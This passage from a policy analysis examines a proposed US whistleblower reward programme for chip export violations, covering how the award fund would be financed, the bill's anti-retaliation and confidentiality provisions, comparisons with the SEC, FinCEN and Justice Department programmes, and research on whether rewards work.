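The Treasury would have to set up the Export Compliance Accountability Fund within 90 days of the bill becoming law. When BIS collected a fine in a case that began with or depended on a whistleblower's original information, an amount equal to the whole fine would go into the Fund. A $200 million fine would add $200 million to the Fund, far more than the $20 million to $60 million award.

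BIS could spend the money without asking Congress for a new appropriation each year. It could pay awards and cover the programme's costs, including investigating tips, training staff to protect whistleblowers' identities and running the reporting website. It could use the rest for general export enforcement, but only after paying all outstanding awards.

BIS could use the Fund to investigate tips while awards were still unpaid, so awards would not have first claim on the money. It could not spend the Fund on other enforcement work while any award was outstanding. If the programme was busy, some award would nearly always be outstanding, so BIS might rarely be able to use the Fund for that work.

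At the end of each fiscal year, on 30 September, the money left in the Fund would go to the Treasury's general fund. The Senate-passed text lets the Fund keep the estimated cost of outstanding awards. The introduced text did not, so the transfer could have emptied the Fund just before an award was due.

Suppose BIS collected a $200 million fine in August 2030, spent $5 million on the programme and expected to pay a $40 million award. Under the Senate-passed text, $155 million would go to the Treasury on 30 September. If BIS later set the award at $60 million, the Fund would be $20 million short until another case brought in money. BIS could avoid such a shortfall by setting aside 30 percent of every fine.

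The House texts would have the Fund keep the greater of $100 million, adjusted for inflation, and the amount needed to cover pending awards. In the same example, $95 million would go to the Treasury and the Fund could pay the $60 million award in full. The disadvantage is that up to $100 million could sit in the account even when BIS owed no awards.

The House texts lack the Senate's rule that BIS must cover start-up costs from its existing budget, but BIS would presumably have to do so anyway until the first deposit arrived, which could take years. For example, Applied Materials settled in 2026 over shipments that began in 2021.

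The Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), puts the average cost of a BIS employee at $240,000 a year, so the nine people needed to check 1,000 reports a year would cost about $2.2 million. BIS could probably find that much in its budget. Investigating the credible reports would cost much more and might not lead to any fines.

### Whether criminal fines could enter the Fund

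Most federal criminal fines go to the Crime Victims Fund, which pays for victim compensation and services. The law that created it has a short list of fines that go elsewhere. The Senate-passed text adds the new export Fund to that list, which suggests that criminal fines in whistleblower cases should go there.

But another clause of the bill keeps any money owed to the Crime Victims Fund out of the export Fund. The two clauses are circular, because each fund excludes criminal fines that belong in the other.

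The bill's rule on deposits seems to exclude criminal fines, because it covers only fines that the Secretary of Commerce collects in actions the Secretary brings, and the Justice Department brings criminal prosecutions. But on that reading, the change to the Crime Victims Fund law would have no effect, and courts usually try to avoid reading a clause as pointless.

The introduced text contained the change to the Crime Victims Fund law but not the clause protecting that fund. The Senate-passed text contains both and corrects a wrong cross-reference in the change, so somebody evidently looked at the change again and may not have kept it by mistake. The most likely result is still that only civil fines would enter the export Fund, but Congress should settle the question by deleting one of the clauses.

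The House texts are clearer. They do not change the Crime Victims Fund law, and they bar the bill from reducing what that fund receives. Both chambers' texts also protect a fund for victims of state-sponsored terrorism, which receives certain penalties connected with countries such as Iran. That protection would seldom matter in cases about chips for China.

A whistleblower could receive an award based on a criminal fine under ECRA even if the fine went to the Crime Victims Fund. BIS would then have to pay the award with money from other cases. At $1 million per violation, each criminal fine would add at most $300,000 to what the award fund owed, so these awards alone are unlikely to empty it.

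### The shortage at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives markets, has shown how a reward fund can run short even when whistleblowers' cases bring in large fines. Its fund pays awards and covers its whistleblower office's running costs. The fund can take in new penalties only while its balance is $100 million or less. Penalties that the CFTC collects when the balance is higher go to the Treasury, even if it will later owe awards in those cases.

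In 2021 the CFTC was considering an award that threatened to exhaust the fund and leave the office without money for its staff. Congress passed the CFTC Fund Management Act that July, which put up to $10 million in a separate account for the office's costs. In October the CFTC announced an award of nearly $200 million to one person. That person's information had also contributed to cases by another US regulator and a foreign one, whose penalties did not go into the CFTC's fund.

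The Senate-passed text avoids two of the causes of that shortage. It does not block new deposits when the Fund's balance reaches a limit, and it does not pay awards for other agencies' cases. As long as BIS sets aside enough before the yearly transfer, each civil fine would cover the award for that case.

The House's $100 million reserve would not have covered an award as large as the CFTC's, but the House texts would let the Fund keep more if pending awards required it. The Fund could still run short when paying awards for related actions. If a tip led to a $2 million BIS fine and a $500 million penalty from another agency, only the $2 million would enter the Fund. BIS could protect the Fund by paying little or nothing for the larger case, but the whistleblower would then lose most of the benefit of the House's broader rule.

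No version gives BIS a separate account for running costs like the one Congress created for the CFTC. If a large award emptied the Fund, BIS would have to use its ordinary budget to pay the people investigating new tips, or stop some of their work until another fine came in.

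## Protection against retaliation and exposure

A whistleblower may wait years for an award, but her employer can fire her as soon as it learns of her report. The bill would let her sue an employer that punished her for reporting, and it would limit what the Commerce Department could reveal about her.

### What an employer could not do

Under the text the U.S. Senate passed, an employer may not dismiss, demote, suspend, threaten, harass or otherwise discriminate against a whistleblower at work because of a lawful report. The ban covers reports to the employer, to a law enforcement agency and to BIS. It also covers starting, testifying in or helping with an investigation or legal case that arises from what the whistleblower told BIS.

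The ban on retaliation applies to employers of any size, but it covers only how they treat their own workers. A self-employed lorry driver who lost a contract after reporting a smuggler would probably have no claim. Federal employees doing their jobs are not whistleblowers under the bill, so a BIS agent who complained that superiors had blocked a case would have to rely on other laws.

A whistleblower is protected even if she is wrong about the violation or does not qualify for an award. She loses protection if she knew her information was false, which implies that she keeps it after an honest mistake.

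Proving the employer's motive would often be difficult. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a safety executive OpenAI dismissed within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a colleague, which she denies. An employer in an export case could just as easily blame missed deadlines, and the bill does not shift the burden of proof to the employer.

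### Suing the employer

The whistleblower could go straight to a federal district court. In this, the bill follows Dodd-Frank, the 2010 financial reform law that created the SEC's reward programme. Sarbanes-Oxley, an older law on corporate fraud, requires employees to complain to the Labor Department first, within 180 days, as the U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Digital Realty Trust, Inc. v. Somers* (2018).

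If she won, the court would have to order the employer to give her back her job, with the seniority she would otherwise have had. The employer would also owe her twice her lost pay, with interest, plus her litigation costs, including expert witnesses and reasonable lawyers' fees.

Suppose a shipping manager at a server reseller in Texas earns $120,000 a year. On 3 May 2027 she sends BIS a customer's false certificate. Her employer finds out and dismisses her on 1 September. Six months later she starts another job at $80,000 a year, and on 1 September 2029 a court rules in her favour.

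She would have earned $240,000 at the reseller in those two years, and she earned $120,000 in her new job. Courts normally subtract the new earnings, which leaves $120,000 in back pay. The bill doubles that to $240,000, before interest.

These remedies work best for someone who has lost a well-paid job at a solvent company. An employee who stayed on full pay while her managers harassed her would have no back pay to double. Sarbanes-Oxley expressly compensates employees for other kinds of harm, but Dodd-Frank and the chip bill do not. A shell company that has closed cannot give an employee her job back or pay her.

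The bill bars an employee from suing more than six years after the retaliation "or" more than three years after the employee learned, or should have learned, the relevant facts. It does not specify whether the earlier or the later of these two deadlines applies. It also bars any suit after ten years.

The later date makes more sense, because otherwise the six-year limit would always expire before the ten-year limit could matter. The U.S. Supreme Court has described Dodd-Frank's almost identical limits as giving employees "at least six years", but only in passing. A cautious lawyer would use the earlier date. For the Texas manager, the last day to sue would be:

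| When she learns why she lost her job | If the later date counts | If the earlier date counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September 2027, the day of her dismissal | 1 September 2033 | 1 September 2030 |
| 1 June 2032 | 1 June 2035 | 1 September 2033 |
| 1 June 2036 | 1 September 2037 | 1 September 2033, already past |

Congress could settle this by adding "whichever occurs last", as it did in the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government that has the same three periods.

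### Employees who tell only their employer

A more serious problem is that the Senate-passed text may not protect an employee who warns only her manager. It protects reports to an employer only if they come from a "whistleblower", which it defines as someone who gives information to the Secretary.

The Supreme Court has ruled on very similar wording. Paul Somers, a vice president at the data centre owner Digital Realty, said the company fired him shortly after he told senior managers about suspected violations of securities law. He had not told the SEC, and he had missed the deadline for a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint. He sued under Dodd-Frank, which protects some internal reports but defines a whistleblower as someone who informs the SEC.

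Somers lost 9–0, according to SCOTUSblog's *Digital Realty Trust, Inc. v. Somers*. The justices held that a person must meet the law's definition of a whistleblower before it matters whether the law protects what he did.

Somers and the US government argued that this reading would make the protection for internal reports almost useless. The Court answered that it would still protect people who reported both to their employer and to the SEC. The SEC keeps names secret, so an employer may know only about the internal report and dismiss someone for that. About 80 percent of the people who received SEC awards in 2016 had reported to their employer first.

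A court would very probably read the chip bill the same way, because its definitions also apply throughout the new section. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, sees the decision as a guide to how the justices now interpret statutes in general. A judge could also assume that senators writing in 2026 knew about the 2018 ruling.

The House texts, H.R. 6322 and Kean's June amendment, avoid the problem by protecting people who report internally or to law enforcement, even if they never contact the Commerce Department. The table shows who would be protected from dismissal for reporting.

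| What the employee did before her dismissal | Senate-passed text | House texts |
|---|---|---|
| Told BIS | protected | protected |
| Told only her manager | probably not protected | protected |
| Told only the FBI | probably not protected | protected |
| Told her manager and BIS, but the employer knew only about the first report | protected | protected |
| Told only a newspaper | not protected | not protected |

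Under the Senate-passed text, protection could depend on whether an employee reports to BIS before the company retaliates. If the Texas manager warned her boss on Monday and planned to write to BIS on Wednesday, the company could dismiss her on Tuesday without breaking this law. She would be safer telling BIS first, even if her boss would have stopped the shipment as soon as he heard.

The gap is worst for compliance staff and auditors who rely on the 120-day exception to qualify for an award. An auditor who warned her supervisor and then waited 120 days to contact BIS would have no protection under the bill during the wait.

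In *Digital Realty*, the Court noted that Sarbanes-Oxley already protected many people who reported internally. Workers who discover chip smuggling may not have that protection, because Sarbanes-Oxley covers only certain companies and mainly concerns fraud and securities violations. Some state laws might protect them. Kean's amendment expressly preserves rights under other federal and state laws, and the Senate-passed text probably leaves those rights in place too.

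Neither chamber's text expressly protects someone who tells Congress, although Sarbanes-Oxley does. A whistleblower who thought BIS had wrongly dismissed her report would therefore take a risk by complaining to a senator. She might be protected if a court decided she was assisting an investigation related to her report.

### Confidentiality agreements and forced arbitration

The House texts also forbid employers from impeding anyone's efforts to contact the Commerce Department directly about a possible export violation. The ban would cover a severance agreement requiring a departing salesman to keep quiet, or a manager's threat to sue anyone who talked to BIS. The Senate-passed text has no such ban.

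AI companies have used agreements that restrict what employees can say. Sayidali and colleagues report that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In June 2024, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained publicly that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns. Their concerns were about AI safety, but similar agreements could also deter people from reporting illegal exports.

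The House text's ban on silencing people could be difficult to enforce, because the text expressly lets people sue only over dismissal or other discrimination. BIS might be able to fine the employer instead, because the ban would be in the part of ECRA whose violations BIS can punish. For the same reason, BIS might be able to fine employers for retaliation under either chamber's text, though neither mentions such fines.

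Neither chamber's text deals with forced arbitration. Many American employers require new staff to agree to take any dispute to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Courts generally enforce these agreements unless Congress has ruled them out, as it has for Sarbanes-Oxley retaliation claims. Congress did not do this for Dodd-Frank claims, and in 2014 a federal appeals court sent one such claim to arbitration.

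The same would probably happen under the chip bill unless Congress added a sentence to prevent it, even though the bill gives whistleblowers the right to sue in federal court. An arbitrator could still award double back pay, but the hearing would normally be private and the loser would have little chance of a successful appeal.

### Workers in Malaysia, Singapore and China

Many of the people best placed to report chip smuggling work in Asia. The bill would let them earn the same awards as Americans, but it would probably not protect them from dismissal.

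US courts presume that a law applies only inside the United States unless Congress has clearly indicated otherwise. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied that presumption to Dodd-Frank in *Liu Meng-Lin v. Siemens AG* (2014). Liu, a Taiwanese compliance officer at the Chinese subsidiary of the German company Siemens, said he lost his job after reporting suspected bribery of officials in China and North Korea.

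The court ruled that Dodd-Frank did not protect him. It found the words "no employer", which the chip bill also uses, too general to show that Congress meant to cover employers abroad. It also ruled that the trading of Siemens shares in New York was not enough for the protection to apply.

Liu had also argued that people abroad could receive SEC awards, so the protection should reach them too. The court rejected this argument, as Orrick's *Second Circuit Holds Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Does Not Apply Extraterritorially* (2014) explains. A worker suing under the chip bill could make a somewhat stronger version of it, because the bill includes non-citizens in its definition of a whistleblower. But including non-citizens doesn't necessarily extend the protection abroad, since a Malaysian citizen, for example, may work in Texas.

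The worker could also point out that ECRA governs re-exports between foreign countries, but that might not help. When Congress expressly applies one provision abroad and doesn't say whether another applies there, courts tend to infer that it meant the second to apply only in the United States.

Later decisions have gone the same way, even where the connection with the United States was closer. Tayo Daramola worked from Montreal for Oracle's Canadian subsidiary, but he managed projects for American colleges, had supervisors in the United States and reported suspected fraud to the SEC. In 2024 another appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, ruled against him because his employment was based in Canada. In its opinion (FindLaw's *Daramola v. Oracle America, Inc*), the court also rejected his argument that using Oracle's computers in California made the case American.

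The opinion also describes a 2022 ruling against an American citizen who worked for Morgan Stanley in Hong Kong. He had raised concerns with superiors in New York and alleged that people in the United States had organised the retaliation. He lost because he worked abroad for a foreign subsidiary, under a contract governed by Hong Kong law.

Both courts accepted that US law might apply if an overseas employee's relationship with an American parent company was close enough. That exception would not help the Malaysian reseller's employee in the earlier example, because the reseller has no American parent. An engineer at an American server maker's Singapore subsidiary would be in much the same position as the Morgan Stanley employee. Someone employed directly by a California company and sent to Singapore for six months would have a better case.

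A worker in China would face additional danger because the country's Data Security Law forbids giving data stored there to foreign law enforcement agencies without official approval. Employment law in any of the three countries might offer some protection, but it may not cover reports to a foreign government.

Congress could state that the retaliation ban applies abroad. This would mostly help people who work for foreign subsidiaries of American companies, because a US court could make the parent pay. A judgment against a Malaysian reseller with no American assets would be hard to enforce. Most workers in Asia are best protected if their employer never learns that they made a report.

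### What the Commerce Department would have to keep secret

The bill would bar Commerce Department staff from disclosing anything that could reasonably be expected to reveal a whistleblower's identity. This includes names as well as documents that could identify the whistleblower, such as a delivery schedule that a company had sent to only three employees.

The bill also exempts this information from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request federal records. A journalist or a smuggler's lawyer could not get it through such a request.

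But staff could disclose it where the Privacy Act allows. That 1974 law, which covers government records about individuals, permits some disclosures, such as those to congressional committees or under court orders. It protects only US citizens and permanent residents, so it is unclear how this exception would work for a whistleblower in Malaysia.

A defendant could learn the whistleblower's identity if BIS or another agency brought a public case and had to disclose it to the defence. This should be rare in civil cases, because BIS settles most of them. In a criminal trial, a whistleblower who testified could not normally stay anonymous, because defendants have a constitutional right to confront the witnesses against them.

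Prosecutors could reveal information earlier, because the bill preserves the Attorney General's power to present evidence to a grand jury and to share it with potential witnesses and defendants during a criminal investigation. If a member of the group chat in the Texas smuggling case had sent BIS a screenshot, and prosecutors had shown it to a suspect, he might have worked out which of the 20 to 30 members took it.

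A whistleblower who sued her employer would usually also have to give up her secrecy, because court records normally name the person suing.

### Sharing with other agencies and foreign police

The Secretary could share a whistleblower's identifying information with other agencies when he considered it necessary for the purposes of the export control law. He would not need her consent or have to tell her.

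Both chambers' texts allow sharing with federal law enforcement, national security agencies, regulators and foreign law enforcement. The House texts limit the regulators to federal or state bodies, while the Senate wording might include foreign ones. The Senate-passed text also allows sharing with self-regulatory organisations, such as the private bodies that police stockbrokers. These organisations have little to do with chips, so the senators may have copied the phrase from securities law.

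American agencies would have to keep the information as confidential as the Commerce Department does, but foreign police would only have to give the assurances the Secretary considered appropriate.

BIS will sometimes need help from foreign police, because its agents cannot search a warehouse in Penang on their own authority. But a local officer who learns the informant's name might know the smuggler, or might repeat the name to someone who does. BIS could reduce this risk by passing on the address and delivery date without identifying the informant, though the bill does not require it to.

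The bill sets no penalty of its own for an official who leaks a whistleblower's name, and it does not limit which Commerce Department officials may see the name. This may worry potential whistleblowers, given the disputed claims that senior officials impeded chip smuggling cases.

### When an anonymous whistleblower must give a name

A whistleblower could avoid many of these risks by reporting anonymously, for example through a lawyer. BIS could require her to identify herself before it paid her an award, and probably would, because it would need to check that she was not on an excluded list and had not obtained the information through a disqualifying job. By then the government would usually have collected the fine, so she could decide whether the money was worth the risk of identifying herself.

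Anonymity could also make it harder for her to sue for retaliation if her employer guessed that she had made the report. Under the Senate-passed text, she would have to prove that she gave BIS information before the retaliation began. Her lawyer should therefore keep a dated copy of the report and proof that BIS received it.

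## What reward programmes have achieved elsewhere and whether it would carry over

The bill's sponsors modelled it on the Securities and Exchange Commission's programme. The SEC has paid whistleblowers since 2012, so there is a long record of what rewards can achieve against securities fraud. The Treasury and the Justice Department run newer programmes that are closer to export controls but have produced far fewer results so far.

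### The SEC's record

Congress created the SEC's programme in 2010. The agency's rules took effect in August 2011 and it paid its first award a year later, according to *Fincen's failure to write whistleblower rules damages its mission*, an opinion piece in American Banker. The Employment Law Group's *Whistleblowers Welcomed* (2026) reports more than $6.3 billion in sanctions collected and more than $2.2 billion in awards since then.

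Those two totals can't cover exactly the same cases, because awards would then be 35 percent of the money collected, and the SEC's limit is 30 percent. Awards for other agencies' cases may explain part of the gap. The totals also don't show how much the SEC would have collected without tips, because its own investigators might have found some of the frauds.

In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, the SEC received about 27,000 tips and awarded just over $60 million to 48 people, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Two people sent about 12,000 of those tips. Carlton Fields' *Is SEC Whistleblower Program Topping Out?* reports that the same two people sent about 7,000 in 2023 and 14,000 in 2024.

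| Fiscal year | All tips | From those two people | From everyone else | People given awards | Total awarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18,000 | 7,000 | 11,000 | 68 | nearly $600 million |
| 2024 | 25,000 | 14,000 | 11,000 | 47 | $255 million |
| 2025 | 27,000 | 12,000 | 15,000 | 48 | $60 million |

Tips from everyone else rose by more than a third in 2025, although Carlton Fields had suggested, based on the first two years, that the programme was levelling off.

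The amount awarded varies widely because a few large cases account for much of it. *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026) reports that the SEC made 65 awards worth more than $158 million in fiscal 2026. Smoak still thinks the agency has become stingier than in its years of record awards. Awards also depend on how much the agency collects. It obtained orders for $1.095 billion in fiscal 2026, down from a record $8.2 billion two years earlier (SEC, 2026), so awards could well shrink later in the decade.

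Most tips earn nothing. In 2025 the SEC made one award for roughly every 300 tips, leaving out the two frequent senders, and the money awarded came to about $4,000 per tip. These figures are only a rough guide, because the awards were for tips from earlier years and an insider with documents has much better odds than the average sender. Even people who went on to claim an award usually failed, and the SEC turned down 275 claimants that year. It commonly refuses claims because investigators never used the tip, the tip contained no original information, or the person sent it only after the SEC had asked about the subject.

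The SEC report gives no average waiting time, but it shows that the agency paid about $170 million in 2025, far more than it awarded. About $110 million of the payments were for awards from earlier years, according to Outten & Golden's *A Year of Change, A Year in Review* (2026). The SEC decides on an award only after it has won or settled the case and whistleblowers have applied for a share. Someone who reports a smuggler to BIS would probably wait years too.

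Most of the SEC's tips come from the United States. The agency doesn't publish the share from abroad, but the leading foreign sources in 2025 were Canada, the United Kingdom, Italy, Germany and China. Some people in China are evidently willing to contact a US agency, although the ranking doesn't show how many were insiders or whether their information was useful.

### Whether a chip smuggling tip can already earn a reward

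The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury's bureau for fighting money laundering, runs the department's reward programme. The programme covers violations of the Bank Secrecy Act, which sets banks' duties to detect money laundering, and of three laws behind US sanctions. Paul, Weiss' *Race to Report* notes that the programme does not cover ECRA.

Most chip smuggling therefore falls outside FinCEN's programme. Suppose the Malaysian reseller's employee in the earlier example learns that the real buyer is a Chinese company on BIS's Entity List but not on any Treasury sanctions list. Selling it the servers without a licence breaks the export rules, but FinCEN could not pay her for reporting the sale. If the buyer were in Iran, the same sale could also violate sanctions, and she might qualify for 10 to 30 percent of the penalties if they exceeded $1 million. A clerk at a US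 bank might qualify by showing that the bank had ignored suspicious payments for the servers.

The whistleblower could also claim a share of the penalties in other agencies' cases based on the same information, which might include a BIS fine, but only if one of those sanctions or banking cases succeeded first. This doesn't help someone who knows only about an export violation.

FinCEN has not started paying awards and will begin processing and paying them only once it has issued a final regulation, according to its *Whistleblower Program*. It proposed one on 1 April 2026, more than five years after Congress created the programme, according to Covington's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Implement Its Whistleblower Program* (2026). In late November, FinCEN's *Program Updates* still listed no final version. Senators Grassley and Fetterman had urged the bureau to finalise the regulation, worried that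 whistleblowers apparently could not receive awards without it.

People have sent FinCEN tips anyway, at least 270 between 2021 and May 2024, or around 80 a year (Mayer Brown, 2026). In April 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent cited more than 700 tips about fraud. FinCEN can pass tips to the parts of the Treasury and the Justice Department that enforce the same laws, so some may have led to cases without the public hearing about it.

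The chip bill's programme could face a similar delay. The SEC had rules in place about 13 months after Congress created its programme, while FinCEN has taken more than five years to do much the same work. The Senate-passed text gives BIS only 120 days but sets no penalty for missing the deadline.

The Justice Department's Criminal Division runs the third programme, a pilot for tips about corporate crime. It began in August 2024 for a three-year term, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOJ Announces First-Ever Antitrust Whistleblower Award*, so it will end in August 2027 unless the department extends it. In May 2025 the department added six subjects to the pilot, including corporate sanctions offences and trade and customs fraud. The pilot might cover a tip about a company that falsified customs papers to smuggle chips, but it may not cover a tip about an export control violation that involved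 no such fraud.

It is unclear how much the pilot has paid. *DOJ Antitrust Whistleblower Rewards Program*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that a $1 million award the department announced on 29 January 2026 came from a separate antitrust programme. The award was for a tip about an online seller of used cars.

The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the pilot bases its awards on the property an offender forfeits, whereas FinCEN's proposed rule excludes forfeitures and counts mainly penalties. The pilot's approach would suit smuggling better than the chip bill's, because agents can sometimes seize chips and cash from a smuggler who will never pay a large fine.

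| | SEC | Treasury (FinCEN) | Justice Department pilot | Senate-passed chip bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations covered | securities law | money laundering rules and sanctions | certain corporate crimes | export controls under ECRA |
| Award is a share of | sanctions collected | penalties collected, without forfeitures | forfeited proceeds | fines collected |
| Share | 10–30% | 10–30% | up to 30% | 10–30% |
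| Smallest case that qualifies | over $1 million | over $1 million | over $1 million | no minimum |
| Awards so far | over $2.2 billion | none until the rule is final | unclear | not yet law |

An insider at a company listed on a US stock exchange can also report to the SEC. If a server maker assured investors that it obeyed export controls while its managers knew that its servers were going to China, it may have committed securities fraud, and the SEC could pay for that information. This route does not work against a private reseller in Penang or a shell company in Hong Kong. Most people who know about chip smuggling therefore have no reward available now, and the bill would create one.

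### What studies have found about rewards

The SEC's totals show that rewarded tips lead to cases, but some tipsters would have come forward without a reward. Researchers have tried several ways to isolate the effect of the reward.

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined who exposed 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17 percent, auditors 10 percent and the SEC 7 percent. In healthcare, employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds, compared with 14 percent in other industries. Healthcare companies do much of their business with the government, and the False Claims Act lets a person who sues on the government's behalf over fraud keep part of the money it recovers. The paper concluded that rewards encourage employees to come forward, and it found no sign that they led to more frivolous suits.

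Rewards may not explain all of the gap between 41 and 14 percent, because healthcare differs from other industries in other ways. Its detailed billing records, for example, may make fraud easier for an employee to notice and prove. The study also covers only frauds that somebody exposed, so it cannot show whether employees in other industries knew about frauds that never came to light.

*Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) deals with part of this problem by looking only at suits under the False Claims Act. Federal appeals courts have differed in how easy they make it for a whistleblower to collect, which allowed a comparison of stronger and weaker financial incentives under the same law. Where the incentives were stronger, people filed more suits, the Justice Department investigated them for longer and joined a larger share of them, and a larger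 share ended in a settlement. If rewards mainly attracted bad cases, those shares should have fallen.

One weakness of this result is that a court friendlier to whistleblowers may also frighten defendants into settling, whatever the quality of the case. The result also comes from a system that filters out many weak claims. A whistleblower under the False Claims Act has to file a lawsuit, normally through a lawyer who is paid only if it succeeds and so turns away weak cases, whereas a person sending BIS a tip would need only to fill in a web form.

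*Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (Berger and Lee, 2022) estimates that the SEC's reward programme reduced the likelihood of accounting fraud by 12 to 22 percent at companies newly exposed to rewards. Some states already rewarded people for reporting fraud against the state, which could include fraud by companies in which state pension funds had invested. Those companies served as the comparison group because the SEC's programme changed less for them.

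That is the best evidence here that rewards prevent violations as well as expose them. But nobody can observe fraud that was never caught, so the researchers inferred its likelihood from companies' accounts. The law that created the SEC's programme also changed much else in financial regulation, and some of those changes may have affected the two groups differently.

For *Motivating Whistleblowers* (2020), Butler, Serra and Spagnolo ran a laboratory experiment in which participants played employees who could report a manager's lawbreaking. Financial rewards made participants considerably more likely to report and did little to weaken their other motives. The prospect of being judged by the public encouraged reporting when the public understood the harm that the lawbreaking did, and discouraged it when the public did not. The experiment could isolate the effect of a reward better than the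 other studies, but nobody in it risked a career or a prison sentence.

In *Financial Incentives for Whistleblowers* (2014), Britain's financial regulators advised against rewards, saying there was no empirical evidence that they increased the number or quality of disclosures. That was too dismissive even then, given the healthcare findings, and it is harder to defend now. A 2024 report from the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, concluded that awards do increase reporting, according to *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments* (Sadoudi, 2026), which was published by an outlet that campaigns for whistleblowers.

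None of these studies concerns export controls. Their findings would apply to chip smuggling only if insiders know about the smuggling and want the reward enough to report it, BIS acts on their reports, and somebody is able to pay a fine. Rewards would help more if they also made sellers more careful.

### What insiders know

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on China, backs the bill as a way to encourage "those who witness chip smuggling" to speak up. Erich Grunewald, the researcher who believes a tip exposed the Texas network, makes a similar case. Smuggling has witnesses because servers are heavy, expensive and hard to move without help.

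But securities fraud usually happens inside one company, where an accountant may see both the true and the false figures. In chip smuggling, as in the Texas case, the seller's staff and the warehouse workers may each see only part of the scheme.

A tip doesn't have to describe the whole scheme. An address and a delivery date may be enough if BIS can match them with its licensing records. Large schemes also give more people something worth reporting. For example, the fake servers that prosecutors describe in the Super Micro case would strike almost any worker as odd. It is probably safe to assume that insiders know about schemes of that size, but less safe when a courier carries a few chips in a suitcase.

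### Whether the money would persuade them

Tom Kean, the House sponsor, argues that protections and "meaningful financial incentives" would bring people forward. The British regulators objected that American rewards go only to the few whistleblowers whose information leads to a fine, and the odds of getting an SEC award are indeed low. A reward can still persuade someone who is unlikely to get it, if it is large compared with what she stands to lose.

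Suppose two hypothetical people each see a 10 percent chance of an award. A salesman in California earns $150,000 a year and fears that reporting will cost him ten years' pay, or $1.5 million. A possible $5 million award is worth $500,000 to him on average, so the money alone would not persuade him. A warehouse worker in Malaysia earns $8,000 a year and fears losing two years' pay, or $16,000. A possible $300,000 award is worth $30,000 to her on average, almost twice what she might lose.

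On these assumptions, the reward works better for poorly paid workers abroad than for well-paid Americans, but the bill's ban on retaliation would probably not protect the workers abroad. The sums also leave out dangers that are hard to value in money, such as violence from smugglers or prosecution in China. Even in the United States, 82 percent of the employees in Dyck and colleagues' study whose names became public said that they had been fired, had quit under duress or had seen their duties change significantly.

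Participants in a smuggling scheme are even harder to persuade, since they would be giving up their profits and possibly admitting to a crime. The SEC pays some people who took part in the wrongdoing, but it pays them less. It reduced four awards for that reason in 2025. Prosecutors can offer a smuggler a shorter sentence, which he may value more than money.

The laboratory findings also suggest that social pressure could weaken the reward's effect in the places where BIS most needs informants. In the United States, many people would admire someone who reported smuggling to China. But a Chinese engineer's colleagues might regard the same report as a betrayal, and many people in Malaysia may not see why American export rules should matter to them.

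FinCEN published a bulletin in September 2026 asking for tips about Iran-related finance, and the following month it added translations into seven languages, including Farsi, Arabic and Mandarin. BIS could likewise ask for tips about chip smuggling in Malay, Thai and Chinese. It could also copy an SEC rule that makes smaller awards more predictable. If the SEC expects an award to be no more than $5 million, and the whistleblower did nothing wrong, it normally pays the full 30 percent. The Senate-passed text would allow BIS to announce a similar policy, and a warehouse worker might trust such a policy more than a promise of 10 to 30 percent.

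### Whether BIS could act on the tips

Critics have long warned that rewards attract speculative and malicious reports. The SEC has had this problem, with two people sending it 12,000 tips in one year. If BIS received that many in a year and each took two working days to check, it would need more than 100 staff for those tips alone.

BIS would not spend two days on every near-identical message. It could also ban the worst offenders from reporting, whereas the SEC's power to bar people applies to frivolous claims for awards. The SEC barred only five claimants in 2025. The Senate bill's perjury rule should deter some of the other senders.

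BIS may receive far fewer tips than that. The SEC's 15,000 from ordinary senders include complaints from investors about offerings they bought and prices they watched, and 55 percent of all its tips in 2025 were about market manipulation or fraudulent offerings. Very few people have a similar financial stake in a shipment of servers. FinCEN's 80 tips a year may be a better guide to the early years, although FinCEN could not yet pay for them. BIS might realistically receive from about a hundred to a few thousand tips a year, and at the lower end the volume would not be a problem.

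The more serious doubt is whether BIS could act on good tips. A tip about a pallet in a warehouse may be worthless after a week, whereas a tip about securities fraud loses little value if the SEC takes three months to read it, because the company's accounts will still be there. Rewards would not give BIS more agents abroad or stop the interference by senior officials that insiders allege. Other agencies' experience suggests that BIS is more likely to receive good tips than to be able to respond to them.

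### Whether anyone could pay

The SEC faces the collection problem too. On the last day of fiscal 2025, it recognised that a whistleblower had substantially advanced an investigation, identified important witnesses and saved its staff a lot of time, but the award was worth nothing because the agency had not collected any money in the case.

This happens less often at the SEC because many of its targets are banks, brokers and listed companies, which can pay. The reward would probably work less well against front companies than the SEC's record suggests, unless an insider can connect the scheme to a solvent seller or Congress lets forfeited property count towards awards, as the Justice Department's pilot does.

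### Whether sellers would become more careful

Berger and Lee's findings seem most likely to carry over to server makers, chip distributors and large freight companies, which have many employees, keep records and have a lot to lose. If an employee could earn millions by reporting that managers had ignored clear signs that a buyer was a front company, the managers would have a reason to ask more questions before shipping. This could happen long before BIS paid its first award, and it would not depend on the smuggler having any money.

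The deterrent effect would also be limited. A front company that expects to exist for six months has no reputation to protect, and a reseller whose five staff all share the profits has little to fear from an informant. If manufacturers became more careful, smugglers might buy from smaller resellers instead. That would still raise their costs, because small resellers have fewer servers to sell and would probably charge more for the risk.

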